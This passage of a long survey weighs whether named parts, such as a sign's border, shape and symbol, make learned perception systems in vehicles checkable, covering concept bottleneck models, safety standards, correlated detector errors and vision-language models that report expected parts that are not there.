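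However, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained only on ordinary photographs became sensitive to shape, including the nonaccidental properties in Biederman's theory. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* offers a way to reconcile this with the other findings. Networks seem to detect local features of an outline, such as a corner or a curve, but miss its overall shape. If that is right, a learned detector could detect the edges of a wheel quite well without detecting whether the wheel is attached to a bicycle.

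These results come from particular networks trained in a particular way, so they do not set a limit on what networks can learn. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022) presents evidence that convolutional networks can learn spatial relations. But separating a scene into objects does not by itself capture those relations. *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes that methods for giving each object its own representation were not designed to capture how an object's parts fit together.

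### From human vision to part-based checks

People recognise objects using their parts, the arrangement of those parts and memories of particular views. No experiment in the dispute isolated a bare list of parts and found it sufficient. The psychology therefore doesn't fully support defending part-based checks on the grounds that people recognise objects by their parts, so a machine can too. For example, a Frankenstein contains all the right pieces, so a rule that checks only which pieces are present would accept it, while a person would hesitate.

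Tarr and Bülthoff's complaint about small sets also applies to machines. The German sign recogniser chooses among only 43 signs, so a few colours, shapes and symbols can be enough to tell them apart. Its success resembles people's success at recognising Biederman's paper clips once geons were added. Neither result shows how many parts a system would need to tell a cyclist from everything else that might appear on a street.

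The dispute about human vision has little bearing on whether a machine's reports about parts are true. Engineers would still have to compare a detector's reports with labelled photographs even if Biederman had been right in every detail. They could also still check the sign recogniser's part rule against its 43 correct lists if people recognised everything from stored views.

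## The case that named parts make a decision checkable

Engineers who defend part-based checks start from the problem that nobody can test whether a system meets a requirement until someone has written the requirement down precisely. "Roadwork signs shall be detected" is precise enough for a person, who already knows what a roadwork sign looks like. A network learns what the sign looks like from photographs, and nothing in the requirement rules out a network that responds to traffic cones. Costa de Araujo and colleagues call this a semantic gap between what engineers intend and what they manage to specify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar problem for learning machines in general, whose safety requirements are scattered across regulations, incident reports and unwritten expectations.

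Named parts make a perception system's decisions easier to check. Engineers can specify that a roadwork sign is a white triangle with a red border and a construction symbol, then test the system on each part. Because the decision depends only on the reported parts, they can read how the system gets from those parts to the decision, and they can have a program reject impossible combinations while the car is driving. After a mistake, they can use the report to find where it began.

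### A fast network with slower reasoning behind it

Road signs are easy to specify, but Salay and Czarnecki make the case for harder objects, such as cyclists. In their view, a cyclist is someone using their own effort to propel a vehicle with one or more wheels, and appearance is only a clue. Most cyclists look alike, so a network trained on photographs can recognise them quickly. But they argue that no number of photographs would make it perfect, because there will always be odd-looking cyclists and people who look like cyclists but aren't.

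Their 2022 design copies a widely held theory of human thought. People have a fast, automatic way of thinking that always supplies an answer, and a slow, deliberate one that steps in when the answer seems doubtful and there is time. The machine version works like this:

1. A component called the object normaliser removes the effects of lighting, viewing angle and the like from the image.
2. A fast neural network classifies the object and gives its confidence.
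3. If the confidence is high, or time is short, the car acts on that answer.
4. Otherwise a reasoning program considers what else the object might be and sends yes-or-no questions to fast networks, such as whether there is a wheel. If an answer is itself doubtful, the program can break that question down further.

Salay and Czarnecki point out an apparent paradox in this. The program gets information about the street only through the sensors, so visual networks answer every question. If visual features are enough to answer the questions, they should be enough to recognise a cyclist directly.

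They reply that no single network could learn all the features it might need. Suppose flowers decorating a bicycle mislead the cyclist network. To handle this alone, that network would have to learn about flowers and everything else that might appear on or near a bicycle. The reasoning program can instead call a separate flower network and conclude that flowers don't affect whether something is a cyclist.

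This is a good reason to expect better results on unusual objects, as long as the fast network has low confidence when it is wrong. A confident mistake would never trigger the questions. Salay and Czarnecki also accept that the networks answering the questions limit how much the reasoning can improve on the first answer.

When something appears suddenly in front of the car, there is no time for questions. For this case, the paper proposes using a credible set, which is the smallest set of classes whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen level. In its example, a person is walking a bicycle, and the fast network gives 55% for cyclist, 40% for pedestrian and 5% for car. Choosing the most likely class would give "cyclist", which is wrong. At a level of 95%, the credible set contains both cyclist and pedestrian. An action that is safe for both will be safe at least 95% of the time.

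The guarantee depends on accurate probabilities, meaning that 40% of the objects rated 40% likely to be pedestrians are pedestrians. The guarantee also makes the car more cautious than necessary, and sometimes no action is safe for every class in the set. At a level of 95%, the right class can still be missing from the set one time in twenty. Raising the level to 99% would add "car" to the set in this example, and the action would have to be safe for all three classes.

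Salay and Czarnecki expect each piece of the design to have its own kind of evidence. Engineers could reuse one normaliser for many tasks, which would justify testing it very heavily. People could read the reasoning program's knowledge base, and software could check it for contradictions. But they only sketched the design, so nobody has measured these benefits on it. Jha (2025) presents a similar later design, TrinityAI, which arranges neural networks and logic programs in layers with feedback between them.

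### How a concept bottleneck learns and takes corrections

Concept bottleneck models are simpler, and researchers have built many of them. The survey *What's in the Bottle* (2026) covers two papers on them from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

To make one, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary image network and resize one of its layers so that it has one unit for each named concept. Each training example consists of an image x, the correct label y and a list c of the concepts that apply. They compare three ways of training the part detector g and the part rule f:

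- **Independent:** g learns from the images and f learns from the correct lists. In use, f receives g's reports, including mistakes of a kind it never met in training.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's reports, so f can adjust to g's usual mistakes.
- **Joint:** g and f learn together by minimising one total, L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ).

In the joint total, L_Y measures the error in the label, L_C measures the error in each concept, and λ sets how much the concepts count. If λ is too small, training produces good labels but less accurate concepts. In a test on knee x-rays with λ at 0.01, replacing the reported concepts with the true ones made the labels slightly worse, because the values of the named units no longer matched their concepts well.

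With better settings, the loss in accuracy depended on the task. For the knee x-rays, the model graded arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. Its typical error was 0.42, against 0.44 for an ordinary network. Doctors already grade knees by these concepts, which may be why the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. For photographs of 200 bird species, described by 112 attributes, the model named the wrong species 19.9% of the time with joint training and 24.0% with independent training, against 17.5% for an ordinary network.

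A bottleneck also lets a person correct the system. A radiologist who sees that a reported bone spur is only a flaw in the image can change that entry, and f will recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the concept values recorded in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Engineers can also test the system by changing one entry and seeing how this affects the decision.

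An ordinary network does not allow this. After training, engineers can look for concepts inside it by fitting a simple model, called a probe, to its internal values. On the bird images, probes got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. Even an accurate probe would not show whether the network had used the attribute in its decision.

Koh and colleagues also tested whether named concepts make a system less dependent on backgrounds. They pasted each bird species onto one kind of background for training, such as a forest path, and swapped the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network then got 62.7% of the birds wrong. The bottleneck models did better, but they still got 48% to 50% wrong, which is far from safe. They did better because many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the detector sees it against many backgrounds in training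 and is less likely to associate it with one of them.

### Requirements and rules for the roadwork sign

Costa de Araujo and colleagues trained their sign recogniser sequentially, and rounded each part's score to one or zero before passing it to f. They did this to prevent leakage, where a score carries information about the class beyond the part it represents. They think the rounding partly explains why average accuracy was about 1.7 percentage points below the plain network's. The best runs were closer, at 99.55% for the plain network and 98.15% for the part-based one. Recall averaged over the 43 kinds of sign fell further, from 98.63% to 95.72%, which suggests that the less common signs were affected most.

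Their safety case follows a template by Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd, a diagram in which each claim branches into supporting claims and finally into evidence. The top claim is that the learned system meets its safety requirements in a defined setting. The five claims below it concern the specification, the data, the design, the measured performance and the handling of problems in operation. Costa de Araujo and colleagues list contributions from named parts to all five except the claim about data.

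Named parts most clearly help with measuring performance. With a plain network, "roadwork signs shall be detected" becomes two testable requirements, a minimum recall for roadwork signs and a minimum precision (the share of signs labelled "roadwork" that are roadwork signs). The part-based version adds a minimum recall on roadwork signs for each of four parts: the white ground, the red border, the triangle and the construction symbol. If the system fails only on the symbol, the engineers know what kind of photographs to collect.

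The new requirements can't replace the original two. If the detector finds each of the four parts on 99% of roadwork signs, it could still miss at least one part on as many as 4% of the signs. All six requirements also leave the minimum recall unspecified, so someone still has to decide how much is enough.

The safety case also includes plausibility rules, which a program could check while the car is driving. A report must contain exactly one main colour and one shape. It may contain at most one border colour, three numbers and three symbols. Costa de Araujo and colleagues print four photographs with faulty reports, and the table shows the result of applying the rules to each report.

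| Actual sign | Parts reported | Label given | Wrong entries | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadwork | White, red border, triangle | Yield | 1 | None |
| End of 80 km/h limit | White, red border, round, 8, 0, diagonal stripes | End of 80 km/h limit | 1 | None |
| Beware of ice or snow | Blue, round, arrow to bottom right | Keep right | 7 | None |
| Priority road | None | No entry | 3 | Main colour, shape |

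The rules catch only the priority sign, for which the detector reported nothing. The missed roadwork sign passes every rule, because its report has one main colour, one shape, one border colour and no numbers or symbols. Four examples are too few to estimate how often the rules work, and Costa de Araujo and colleagues do not give a count for the whole test set.

A stricter rule could accept only the 43 correct lists. It would catch the false red border on the 80 km/h sign, but it would still miss the error on the roadwork sign, whose faulty list is the correct list for a yield sign. It would also raise an alarm on all 57 photographs where the system got the label right from a faulty list, because f would have returned a different label if any of those lists had been the correct list for another sign. Those alarms would affect about one photograph in 220, and each would identify a real error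 in the list, even though the label was right.

Costa de Araujo and colleagues also propose measuring how severe a failure is by counting the wrong entries (the Hamming distance). The count is useful for finding badly degraded photographs, such as the one of the ice sign, but it is a poor measure of danger. The missed roadwork sign was the only failure on a safety-critical sign, and it had the lowest count a faulty report can have.

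### Tracing errors and changing the list of parts

Every label error in the roadwork experiment came from the part detector, so engineers who wanted fewer errors would know to work on that component. The part rule still gave the correct label for one in six of the detector's faulty reports.

The part rule's perfect record on correct reports was fairly easy to achieve, since the 43 correct lists are all different and f only had to learn one answer for each. The diagnosis is also incomplete, because the reports show that the detector missed the construction symbol but not why. For other photographs, Costa de Araujo and colleagues looked at the pictures and suggest a dark background, a shadow or poor image quality as the cause. They acknowledge that the detector itself is still a black box.

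Still, knowing which parts cause trouble lets engineers redesign the list. Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues, in *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, worked with the same German signs and also began with 43 parts. In their list, the yield sign differed from most other triangular signs by only one entry, the symbol, even though its triangle points down and theirs point up. Replacing "triangle" with two parts, one for each direction, raised the difference to three entries.

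With the new list, a roadwork sign whose symbol goes undetected no longer looks like a yield sign. The detectors would report an upward triangle with no symbol, which matches none of the 43 signs, so the stricter plausibility rule would catch the error. Heidemann and colleagues tested the change by adding random errors to correct lists at rates of up to 5%. Accuracy on the yield sign fell much less than with the old list, and accuracy on other signs hardly changed. This strongly supports named parts, because the engineers found and reduced a hazard by comparing lists before they had trained any detectors.

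Their design, called a modular concept model, also uses a separate network for each part. In one version, the part rule picks the sign whose correct list is closest to the report. After measuring each network, they retrained four of the weaker ones with extra photographs from Belgian, Arabic and African collections. The detector for the exclamation mark on the general caution sign improved from 91.1% to 95.5%, on a measure that gives equal weight to photographs with and without the symbol. Accuracy for the whole system rose only from 97.66% to 97.83%. But the other 40 networks did not change, so their earlier test results still held, whereas retraining a single large network could have changed its behaviour on any sign.

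### One list for every photograph of a sign

These results depend on what counts as a correct part. Costa de Araujo and colleagues wrote one list of parts for each kind of sign and applied it to every photograph of that sign, instead of labeling each photograph separately. If a branch hides the symbol on a roadwork sign, the correct list still includes the symbol. A detector that reports only what is visible is then marked wrong, while one that infers the symbol from other clues is marked correct.

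The error counts for the test photographs show how often the detector reported the parts that a sign of that kind should have. Those parts usually match the parts in view, but they may not when the sign is in shadow, in bad weather or behind an obstacle, which is when a safety engineer most needs to know whether they do.

The lists also contain no information beyond the label. A detector could learn to recognise a roadwork sign as a whole and then report the four parts listed for that label. It would pass all four extra recall requirements without ever detecting the triangle separately from the rest of the sign. Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, warning that when parts usually occur together, it is hard to tell whether the model has learned each one.

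Koh and colleagues took the same shortcut with the birds. If most photographs of crows showed black wings, they marked every crow as having black wings. When they simulated corrections, they changed only attributes visible in the photograph, and they still called the results optimistic. For the knee x-rays, they had separate concept values for each image, so those results are better evidence that a detector can identify what an individual image shows.

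One remedy is to train and test on signs that do not exist. On real roads, the octagon and the word "STOP" always appear together, so ordinary photographs cannot show which of them a detector responds to. Dankworth and colleagues generated 7,227 images that combine shapes, colours and symbols freely, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. A detector that reports an octagon whenever "STOP" appears will fail on that image. Labelling each photograph separately would also help, but it takes far more work than writing 43 lists.

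### What the road-vehicle standards ask for

Three documents from ISO, the international standards body, set out how carmakers should argue that such systems are safe. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed chip. ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation, as with the missed roadwork sign. According to Costa de Araujo and colleagues, ISO 26262 requires a manufacturer to argue that the system is functionally safe, and ISO 21448 requires it to argue that the shortcomings of a learned component's output will not lead to hazardous behaviour.

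ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to AI. It calls for an assurance argument written for the particular project but sets no detailed product requirements, on the grounds that uses of AI vary too widely and the technology is changing too fast. It also avoids the details of specific AI methods, so a manufacturer may base its argument on named parts but must itself show that they help. ISO has listed the document for revision since February 2026.

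A part-based system may fall under more than one of these documents. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates how much charge a battery has left, explains that engineers still assess the ordinary components of an AI system under ISO 26262. By that reasoning, a hand-written part rule would come under ISO 26262, which has long-established methods, while the learned detector would come under ISO/PAS 8800. The sign recogniser's part rule is a trained network, so it would come under ISO 26262 only if engineers replaced it with a written table of the 43 lists.

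Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers should also improve the system and its safety argument in repeated rounds. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), they should derive the AI's safety requirements partly from weaknesses found during operation. This suits modular concept models, in which engineers can turn a weakness into a requirement for one part and retrain one network.

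The standards do not supply the missing minimum for recall. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It says no one has done this for cars that drive themselves but may need the driver to take over, which is how the roadwork system works. Named parts give engineers more quantities to measure, but engineers must also set targets for them.

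### Newer arguments from 2025 and 2026

Much of the newer work adds named concepts to an existing network instead of building the network around them. This avoids the loss of accuracy that a bottleneck can cause, but the network's decision no longer has to pass through the concepts. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, laid some of the groundwork by attaching small concept models to the inner layers of object-detection networks. A program can then check rules such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle" while the network is running. If a concept model finds eyes where the network reports no obstacle, the program raises an alarm. Schwalbe reports that such checks uncovered a substantial number of errors.

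In *Fighting AI with AI*, Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025) propose taking the concepts from CLIP, a model trained on a huge set of images and their captions. CLIP can score how well a picture matches a phrase, so nobody has to label parts by hand. In their example, a NASA rover must keep moving along a path until it reaches a traffic cone. A monitor compares each camera image with a phrase for "on the path" and another for "cone", treats a score above 0.4 as a yes, and checks the sequence of answers against the requirement.

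They also suggest translating a network's internal values into CLIP's concepts. If the network labels something a truck, engineers could check whether concepts such as "metallic" and "rectangular" are present too. After a mistake, they could see whether the early layers had extracted the wrong concepts or the last layers had produced the wrong label from the right concepts. This would allow the same diagnosis as in the sign recogniser, even though nobody designed the network around parts. Mavridou and colleagues describe their paper as a research idea, and engineers would have to learn the translation into concepts from data and test it.

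*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) makes the idea of a cause more exact by defining two kinds of explanation for a network's decision. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that guarantees the decision as long as they stay the same. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that would change the decision if they changed. In the sign recogniser, the construction symbol alone is a contrastive explanation for "roadwork", because removing it gives "yield". An engineer could use contrastive explanations to find decisions that depend on a single concept and give those concepts the strictest requirements.

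In aviation, proposed guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls for monitoring a system's internal picture of the situation as well as its input and output. The usual target for large passenger aircraft is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). The paper examines a network that locates key points in the camera image during landing, and tests conditions that the network must meet if it relies on sound principles rather than coincidences in its training data. Failing such a test would be a clear warning, but passing is weaker evidence because a network could meet the conditions and still rely on coincidences.

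The most recent proposal is FLUENT, introduced in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026). It explains a label in named concepts and weights each concept according to its detector's measured error rate. The explanation interprets the evidence rather than reconstructing how the classifier reached its answer. But error rates could also improve decisions.

Suppose a car on the motorway passes ten roadwork signs for every yield sign, and its detector misses 5% of construction symbols and wrongly reports one on 1% of yield signs. If the car passes 1,000 roadwork signs and 100 yield signs, the detector will report no symbol on 50 of the roadwork signs and 99 of the yield signs. Leaving aside other warning signs, a white triangle with a red border and no reported symbol is then a roadwork sign about one time in three. The original part rule would classify all of these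 signs as yield signs. A rule that used the error rates could include both types of sign in a credible set and prompt the driver to take over.

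## The case that the weakness moves to the part detectors

Most of the benefits of named parts depend on the detector reporting them correctly. If c(x) stands for the parts that are really in image x, a proof about the part rule has the form "if g(x) = c(x), the label is right". The proof can cover every correct list and still leave open how often the "if" holds. When f makes no mistakes on correct lists, the error rate of the whole system is

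P(label wrong) = P(some part wrong) × P(label wrong, given some part wrong)

In the German sign test, the two factors were 2.7% and 83%, and together they account for all 285 wrong labels. A more tolerant rule could reduce the second factor, but no proof about the rule can reduce the first.

Sceptics argue that part detectors are the same kind of network that engineers distrusted in the first place. The reasons for that distrust apply equally to a network that detects red borders. Engineers could split a wheel into a tyre, a rim and spokes, but they would then need learned detectors for those parts, each of which covers fewer pixels than the whole wheel.

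Parts may even be harder to learn than objects. In *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026) point out that training data mostly describes whole objects, while labels for parts are rare and expensive. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the largest collection of part labels, by number of object types, in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*. It took 50 people about 8,000 hours to label and has only 100 images of each type.

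### Readable models that could not find their parts

Computer vision researchers already tried readable part models in the 1970s, describing objects as assemblies of generalised cylinders, a family of volumes that includes Biederman's geons. The best-known system, Rodney Brooks's ACRONYM, found edges in an image, grouped them into ribbons, and searched for an arrangement of cylinders that would look like those ribbons from some angle. Its reasoning was highly checkable because, as Mundy recalls in *Object Recognition in the Geometric Era*, ACRONYM could essentially prove theorems about whether an arrangement of parts within given tolerances existed.

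The difficulty was getting the parts out of the image. The edges that programs could find in a photograph included those from shadows, surface patterns and clutter, and few matched the clean outline of a cylinder. Dickinson, in *The Evolution of Object Categorization and the Challenge of Image Abstraction*, explains that researchers dealt with this by removing surface markings, controlling the lighting and clearing away the background, until they could assume that each edge belonged to a part. With real objects in ordinary conditions, he writes, recovering the parts "was the stumbling block".

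Mundy gives an example of why better edge-finding was not enough. If light falls equally on two faces of a block, the edge between them may produce no change in brightness. A program can only fill in the missing edge by inferring it from the object's shape, so it needs some information about what the object is before it has found the parts that were supposed to identify it.

In the 1980s many researchers switched from general part models to exact three-dimensional templates of particular objects, and in the 1990s to stored pictures. Programs based on geons ran into the same difficulty as those based on cylinders, and Dickinson reports that researchers abandoned both because they could not recognise real objects in real images. The CIA and the US defence research agency used ACRONYM in a classified project to recognise targets such as submarines in aerial photographs, but it is harder to judge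 because Mundy does not know how well it worked.

Dickinson, writing in the 2000s, thought researchers were right to want parts that many objects could share, and he expected the field to return to them. The old programs also relied on handwritten edge-finding, whereas a modern network can learn to recognise a wheel without tracing its outline. The history therefore shows that a readable rule, even one that supports proofs, could not make a system work when it was unable to find its parts, but it does not show that learned detectors will fail.

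### How several imperfect detectors combine

A natural reply is that the detectors need not be perfect if the rule can tolerate a miss. Suppose an object has four parts and the system finds each one on 98% of such objects. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that missing one part makes it no more likely to miss another. A rule that requires all four parts finds 0.98⁴ = 92.2% of the objects, which is worse than any one of its detectors. A rule that accepts any three finds

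0.98⁴ + 4 × 0.98³ × 0.02 = 99.8%

and so misses only about one object in 430. On these assumptions, mediocre detectors add up to a good check.

However, a rule that tolerates a missing part can confuse one object with another. A yield sign has three of the four parts of a roadwork sign, so a rule that accepted any three would report every correctly described yield sign as roadwork. The calculation helps only when no other object has three of the same parts.

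The detection rate also depends heavily on the detectors missing parts independently of one another. Suppose there is a 1% chance that some condition, such as fog or a dirty lens, hides every part at once. The any-three rule's detection rate then falls to 0.99 × 99.8%, or about 98.8%.

| Recall for each part | Parts required | Independent errors only | With a 1% chance of losing every part |
|---|---|---|---|
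| 98% | All four | 92.2% | 91.3% |
| 98% | Any three | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| 99.9% | Any three | 99.999% | 99.0% |

The shared condition causes about four-fifths of the misses in the second row, so better detectors would help little. In the third row, reducing each detector's misses from 2% to 0.1% lowers the system's miss rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. Safety engineers use the term "common-cause failure" when one condition makes several checks fail at once.

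Measuring each detector separately will not show how often the detectors miss parts of the same object. If the system finds each part on 98% of objects, it could find between 96% and 100% of the objects under the any-three rule. The figure is 96% if misses always come in pairs, and 100% if the detectors never miss two parts of the same object. Engineers would have to count how often the detectors miss two or more parts of the same object. The requirements proposed for the roadwork sign set a minimum recall for each part but do not limit how often parts are missed together.

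The sign test offers weak evidence that such misses happen. In two of the four faulty reports that Costa de Araujo and colleagues printed, the detector had missed every part of the sign. One of these signs, the warning about ice or snow, has four parts. If the detector missed each part 2% of the time and the errors were independent, it would miss all four about once in six million photographs, but the test set had only 12,630.

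### Whether separate checks fail together

Software engineers once hoped to get reliable programs in much the same way. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

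Each program was very good on its own. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect about 126 cases in which two or more failed together, based on their individual failure rates. There were 1,255, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one version. For example, some programmers wrote a check for whether three points lie on a straight line but overlooked one of the ways the points can be arranged. One version with this fault failed on 231 cases, and another failed on 37 of the same cases. The programmers had worked separately but found the same part of the problem difficult.

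Knight and Leveson tested only one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and were cautious about generalizing. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at the reliability life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

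Learned vision models also tend to fail together. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about pictures. They came from eight families, and models in the same family had similar designs and training. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Bugaud estimated that the 17 models were equivalent to only about three independent voters. On one test, a weighted vote of all 17 was right 86.7% of the time, against 86.3% for the best single model. Across three tests, the best model was right and the majority wrong on 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions.

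Choosing more accurate models may not remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer, and that this was more common when both models were accurate. If part detectors behave the same way, improving them will reduce the number of errors, but the remaining errors will be more likely to coincide.

Part detectors should make less correlated errors than Bugaud's models, however. Those models all answered the same question, so they could all fail on a hard one, whereas part detectors each look for a different part in the same image. For example, a branch that hides the symbol on a sign may leave the border visible. None of these studies measured how much less correlated the errors would be.

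In a concept bottleneck model, one network reports all the parts, so a flaw in its early layers can affect every report. Heidemann and colleagues gave each part its own network, which removes that cause of shared errors, but the networks still depend on the same camera and weather. Separate networks may also be built from the same large pretrained model, since developers often adapt one model to many tasks. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) treats this as one way errors spread from one model to others.

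### How well current systems find parts

Defenders of part-based checks can answer that engineers can test each part detector separately and retrain the weak ones, as Heidemann and colleagues did. Detectors have also improved much since ACRONYM and now work on ordinary photographs.

Li and colleagues measured how well a standard network outlines parts in photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. They used average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when the network finds more of the parts and falls when it makes false detections. A part counts as found only if the network's outline overlaps enough with one drawn by a person. The network scored 37.2. The score rose to 40.7 when the researchers also gave it the object's category, so that it could rule out parts that kind of object doesn't have. With a looser standard for overlap, the scores were 58.6 and 64.4.

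These figures reflect naming errors as well as missed parts, so the network did not necessarily miss 60% of the parts. There were more than 3,300 kinds of part, and a cat's head and a dog's head counted as different kinds, so a perfect outline with the wrong animal's name was an error. Still, whole objects were clearly easier. Some smaller networks that Li and colleagues tested on both tasks scored 28 to 32 on parts and about 54 to 58 on whole objects.

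General-purpose models show a similar gap. Mehrab and colleagues compared systems that mark the region matching a phrase such as "cat's tail". Each system's score is the area its region shares with the correct one, divided by the area the two cover together, averaged over all requests. The table gives scores out of 100 on one collection of everyday photographs.

| System | Whole objects | Parts |
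|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B (2024) | 83.5 | 13.8 |
| SAM3 | 85.3 | 33.1 |
| Mehrab and colleagues' smaller model | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| Mehrab and colleagues' larger model | 89.6 | 40.3 |

Scores for parts have nearly tripled since LISA, while scores for whole objects had little room to rise. The results also vary a lot with the images. The smaller of the two new models scored 56.9 on a second collection of parts and 75.6 on a third, which supplied some of its training images. In *PARTONOMY* (Blume, Kim and colleagues, 2025), further training on part labels also raised the score of a version of LISA from 5.9% to 33.6% on identifying and outlining the parts of 534 kinds of object.

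Some rules don't require outlining a part. The sign recogniser only has to detect that a triangle is present, and the detectors built for German signs do this far more reliably than these scores suggest. Telling a cup from a pail, or a cyclist from someone walking beside a bicycle, also requires locating the parts. For objects like these, the current figures are considerable evidence for the sceptic's view.

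### Parts inferred from the object

Knowing what the object is can make its parts easier to find. This knowledge raised the score in Li and colleagues' test, and Mehrab and colleagues got part of their improvement by having the model locate the whole object first. Blume and colleagues found that models without extra training outlined parts slightly better when they named the object first, but this advantage mostly disappeared in those with extra training.

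This is a sensible way to find a part, but it can undermine a check. Suppose a system mistakes a person walking beside a bicycle for a cyclist, then reports feet on pedals because cyclists usually have them there. The reported parts fit the label, so the part rule approves it. The evidence for the label comes from the original mistake, which is another kind of common-cause failure. Blume and colleagues noticed models naming parts that they seemed to have memorised from text, as in "a fish must have a fin".

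Ordinary photographs rarely expose this, because most objects in them have their usual parts. A detector that always reported the usual parts would have almost perfect recall. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) therefore edited an essential part, such as an aeroplane's engines, out of each of 118 pictures. They asked ten vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, whether the part was visible. The models were right 93% to 98% of the time on the original pictures, but only 44% to 75% of the time on the edited ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score on the originals and the lowest on the edited pictures.

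The experimenters then gave the models the result of a simulated object detector that had correctly failed to find the part. Most models improved a little, but only two got above 76%, and the best reached 82%. Letting three of the models crop the picture or adjust its contrast made little difference. These results favour keeping the part rule outside the model. An explicit rule that requires an engine would follow the detector's result when it finds none, because the rule doesn't depend on expectations about aeroplanes.

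A larger experiment suggests that the false reports often come from what models have learned is usual for an object. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. People counted correctly on 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number for that object. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) had used a similar test with animals that had an extra leg.

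Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models were getting the usual number from recognising the object in the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 4.3 percentage points, which also suggests that recognising the object interferes with counting. The models gave the usual number in about two-thirds of cases where parts had been removed, compared with 22% to 36% where parts had been added. For a safety check, failing to notice a removed part is the worse error, since a missing part is often what the check is supposed to catch.

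Not every system errs in this direction. *FORGE* (2026) tested five models on sets of factory components, some with one piece missing. All five had trouble noticing a missing flat washer, scoring 23% to 60% on ordinary images. But one, Seed 1.6, recognised only 43% of the complete sets as complete, because it tended to report missing pieces. The models could locate individual components accurately, and the researchers blame the errors on a lack of detailed knowledge about how similar components differ.

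Guo and colleagues also tried two dedicated object detectors, which made a different kind of mistake. YOLOE almost never reported a removed part as present, but it found only about 70% of the parts that were there, even at a very permissive setting. OWLv2 also missed parts at its default setting. When the experimenters lowered its threshold to find more, it began to confuse similar things, and in one picture it mistook another hole for the drain hole they had removed. Guo and colleagues think these errors should be easier to fix than the vision-language models' false reports.

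These results do not show that a detector trained to find one part of a German road sign, which is a different kind of system, would report a symbol that isn't there. But its ordinary test results do not rule this out, because it may have learned to recognise the whole sign instead of the part. Testing it on photographs of the sign with the symbol painted out would show whether it had.

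## Whether a class of objects can be defined by its parts

A part rule can follow its definition and still give wrong answers, because the definition may be wrong. Engineers can check the German sign recogniser's rule because someone could write 43 correct lists of parts to check it against. To check a rule for cyclists this way, they would need lists of parts that fit every cyclist and nothing else. If the lists leave out some cyclists, the car will misclassify them, even though engineers can still prove that the program follows the lists.

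### Signs that come with a definition

Governments have already written the definitions for road signs. The Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, a 1968 treaty, describes them by colour, shape and symbol. In the text published by Riigi Teataja, Estonia's official gazette, the give-way (yield) sign is a triangle pointing down, with a white or yellow ground, a red border and no symbol. The usual warning sign has the same ground and border, but its triangle points up and contains a black or dark blue symbol.

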